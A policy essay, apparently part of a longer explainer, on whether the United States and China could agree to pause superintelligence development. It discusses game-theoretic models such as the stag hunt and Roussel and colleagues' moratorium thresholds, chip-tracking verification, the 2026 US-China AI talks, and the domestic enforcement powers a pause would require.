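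Landemore and Tang think AI companies and countries are in a stag hunt. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a passing hare alone, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, so he goes after the hare only when he stops trusting the others. The stag stands for a frontier that moves slowly enough to be safe, and the hare for a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. If Landemore and Tang are right, governments need good evidence that the others are pausing too, but not a world authority to force them to pause.

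The disagreement is only over the value assigned to racing alone. People who expect the winner to gain lasting power over everyone else will put it above 4, while those who think an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill the winner too will put it below 4. In November, Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins" ("SI", for super intelligence, is his name for AI in general), which sounds like the prisoner's dilemma. But he said at the same press conference that the two countries could work together on safeguards, so he may not regard every form of restraint as a loss.

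Designers can also lower the two-thirds threshold, which is high because pausing while the rival continues is worth nothing in the example. If inspectors could detect cheating within weeks, and the pause let the other side restart at once, pausing alone might be worth 1. Pausing would then be better whenever the rival was more likely than not to pause. A leader several months ahead could take this risk more safely than one whose rival was already level.

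### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues built a more detailed model to test the claim that a moratorium on superintelligence goes against a state's own interest. Two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A state that pauses works more slowly but runs no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. Losing control is worth −*C* to both states, so a *C* of 2 makes the catastrophe twice as bad as a safe win is good.

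If its rival is pausing, a state should pause too when

*C* ≥ *W* × *L* × (1 − e^(−*B*)) / (1 − *s*) − 1.

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and *L* is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The safety level of a racing state, *s*, is 0.85. *B* measures how much speed a state gains by racing. It equals 0.15 divided by a measure of how uncertain everyone is about building superintelligence. One of the paper's examples sets that uncertainty at 0.1, which makes *B* 1.5. For equal rivals in a race where the winner takes everything, the threshold is 1.6. A similar formula gives 8.9 as the point at which a state should pause even if its rival races.

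The results change when one state is well ahead. The table shows the results of the same formulas for equal rivals and for a leader with a 90% chance of winning.

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Equal rivals | Leader with a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Stag hunt | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Stag hunt | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

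When *C* is 2, the strong leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe. The laggard keeps going because it sees the pause as its only chance to overtake. American critics fear China would do the same, and their concern holds over part of the model's range. The laggard joins the pause only when *C* is above about 3.7.

Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller prize for the winner makes a joint pause easier, because losing is then less frightening. If *W* falls to 0.7, the threshold for equal rivals drops from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes a joint pause easier, since a state is less tempted to race to build something that may not be possible.

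They argue that governments increasingly perceive a high cost of losing control, and cite the open letters, opinion polls, summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. But Trump has since revoked the executive order they also cite, and in Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good". He has the most power over an American pause, and he seems to think the cost of losing control, *C*, is quite low.

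Several assumptions favour the paper's conclusion. In the model, a state that pauses still builds superintelligence eventually, and does it without risk, which nobody knows how to do. A pause that gave citizens time to deliberate but left the safety problem unsolved would not bring that benefit. The model also treats each state as one rational person, although an American president has to think about the next election. It includes only two states, and according to the paper, a moratorium would probably be harder to sustain with more. The 15% comes from surveys in which AI researchers disagreed widely. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition.

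### Agreeing on a joint pause and checking it

A joint pause would remove most of the rivalry objection, but the United States and China would have to agree where to stop. If both stopped where they are now, the United States would keep its lead, which gives China a good reason to refuse. If the limit were the level of the best American model, China would be allowed to keep training for some months until it caught up, and American critics would have good reason to reject the deal. Cui Fan, an economist at a university in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. A Chinese negotiator who believed this would probably ask for something in return, such as more chips.

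Inspectors would then need to check that both countries had stopped. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could register each chip at the factory and track who owns it. A large data centre is visible from space, and its electricity use is hard to hide. Inspectors could visit these sites, as they visited missile bases under the arms treaties of the 1980s.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they also need to know what the chips are being used for, because existing models would stay in use during a pause and the chips that run them could also train a new one. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Chips would regularly save a record of the model they were working on. The developer would tell inspectors how it trained the model, and the inspectors would rerun parts of the training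 to see whether the results matched the saved records. This could work, but it would require changes to the chips or their software, and each government would have to trust the other's inspectors not to steal its secrets.

Even a thorough count could miss enough chips to matter. Suppose a country has two million suitable chips and inspectors can account for 95% of them. The other 5% is 100,000 chips, as many as xAI's Colossus data centre had when it opened in 2024. Inspectors would also struggle to detect research into better methods, since that research can need far fewer chips than a full training run.

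An agreement that nobody verifies can fail badly. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. A frontier training run is much easier to find than a laboratory growing bacteria, but harder to identify than a missile.

Landemore and Tang want a global citizens' assembly to serve as a witness. It would have no stake in any laboratory's success, and its independence would help if people suspected the inspectors of working for one side. But a hundred residents can't tell from a visit what a data centre is computing, so they would still depend on technical inspectors. The assembly could choose those inspectors, question them in public and publish their findings. It is less clear whether Beijing would let its own citizens accuse it of cheating, or whether the assembly's word would persuade Washington to stop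 training.

Telling rivals too much about each other's progress can also do harm. Roussel and colleagues cite earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who found that rivals neglect safety more when they know how close the race is. Inspectors should therefore report whether each side has paused, but not what they learn about its models.

### What has come of the US-China talks

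During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The American name is misleading because the two countries have not announced any negotiation over limits on superintelligence.

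Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, and officials set the next for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News*. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would help prepare for a joint pause, because inspectors from both countries would need to agree on what counts as a dangerous model. A week later, nobody had yet said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

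Bessent also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed at the Shenzhen summit that people must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. VOA reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese foreign ministry stated only that AI should stay under human control and mentioned no limits on military systems. It also notes that Joe Biden and Xi made a similar but narrower pledge about nuclear weapons in November 2024. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement leaves both armies free to build stronger systems, as long as a person approves the attack.

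None of this limits training, but small agreements can still help in a stag hunt because each side learns whether the other keeps its word. An incident channel would be an early test. If China and the United States both reported accidents promptly, each might raise its estimate of *p*, whereas hiding them would lower it.

American chip policy works against that trust. Days before the summit, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new restrictions, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, told NDTV that the friendly meeting would not change America's choice to compete. Advocates of a pause face the same conflict, because strict chip controls are the best protection if the United States pauses alone but make China less willing to pause with it. Trump and Xi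 are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Powers over companies and citizens

Enforcing a pause at home would require new powers even if every other country cooperated. Officials would need a register of large data centres and their owners, the right to enter the centres, and access to records of how the chips had been used. They would also need to protect employees who reported violations, and impose penalties large enough to deter a company with billions of dollars at stake. These powers would have some precedent, since American law already lets officials inspect some closely regulated businesses, such as mines and gun dealers, without a warrant.

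Inspections to enforce a pause would affect very few people at first, but the number could grow as training required fewer chips. Suppose that a forbidden run needs 100,000 chips today, and that better methods halve the requirement every eight months. After 15 months, a developer would need about 27,000 chips, which would still require a large industrial site. The number would fall to about 550 after five years and three after ten. The trend may not last that long, especially if the pause slowed research. If it did, officials who began by inspecting a few companies would end up searching universities, small businesses and private homes.

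A ban on research into better methods would keep training expensive for longer, as Paul Christiano's proposal to halt algorithmic progress implies. But officials would have to monitor what researchers wrote, published and perhaps discussed with colleagues. In the United States, such a law would probably conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. A government could also use the same powers against critics unconnected to frontier AI, and people who expected this might be afraid to speak openly in the debate the pause was meant to allow.

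These drawbacks are a strong reason to keep a pause short. A law for a pause of a year or two could limit inspections to the owners of very large data centres, require a judge's approval for any other search, and end the new powers on the day training resumed. An assembly that recommends a pause should vote on the powers as well as the pause, since everyone, including its members, would have to live under them.
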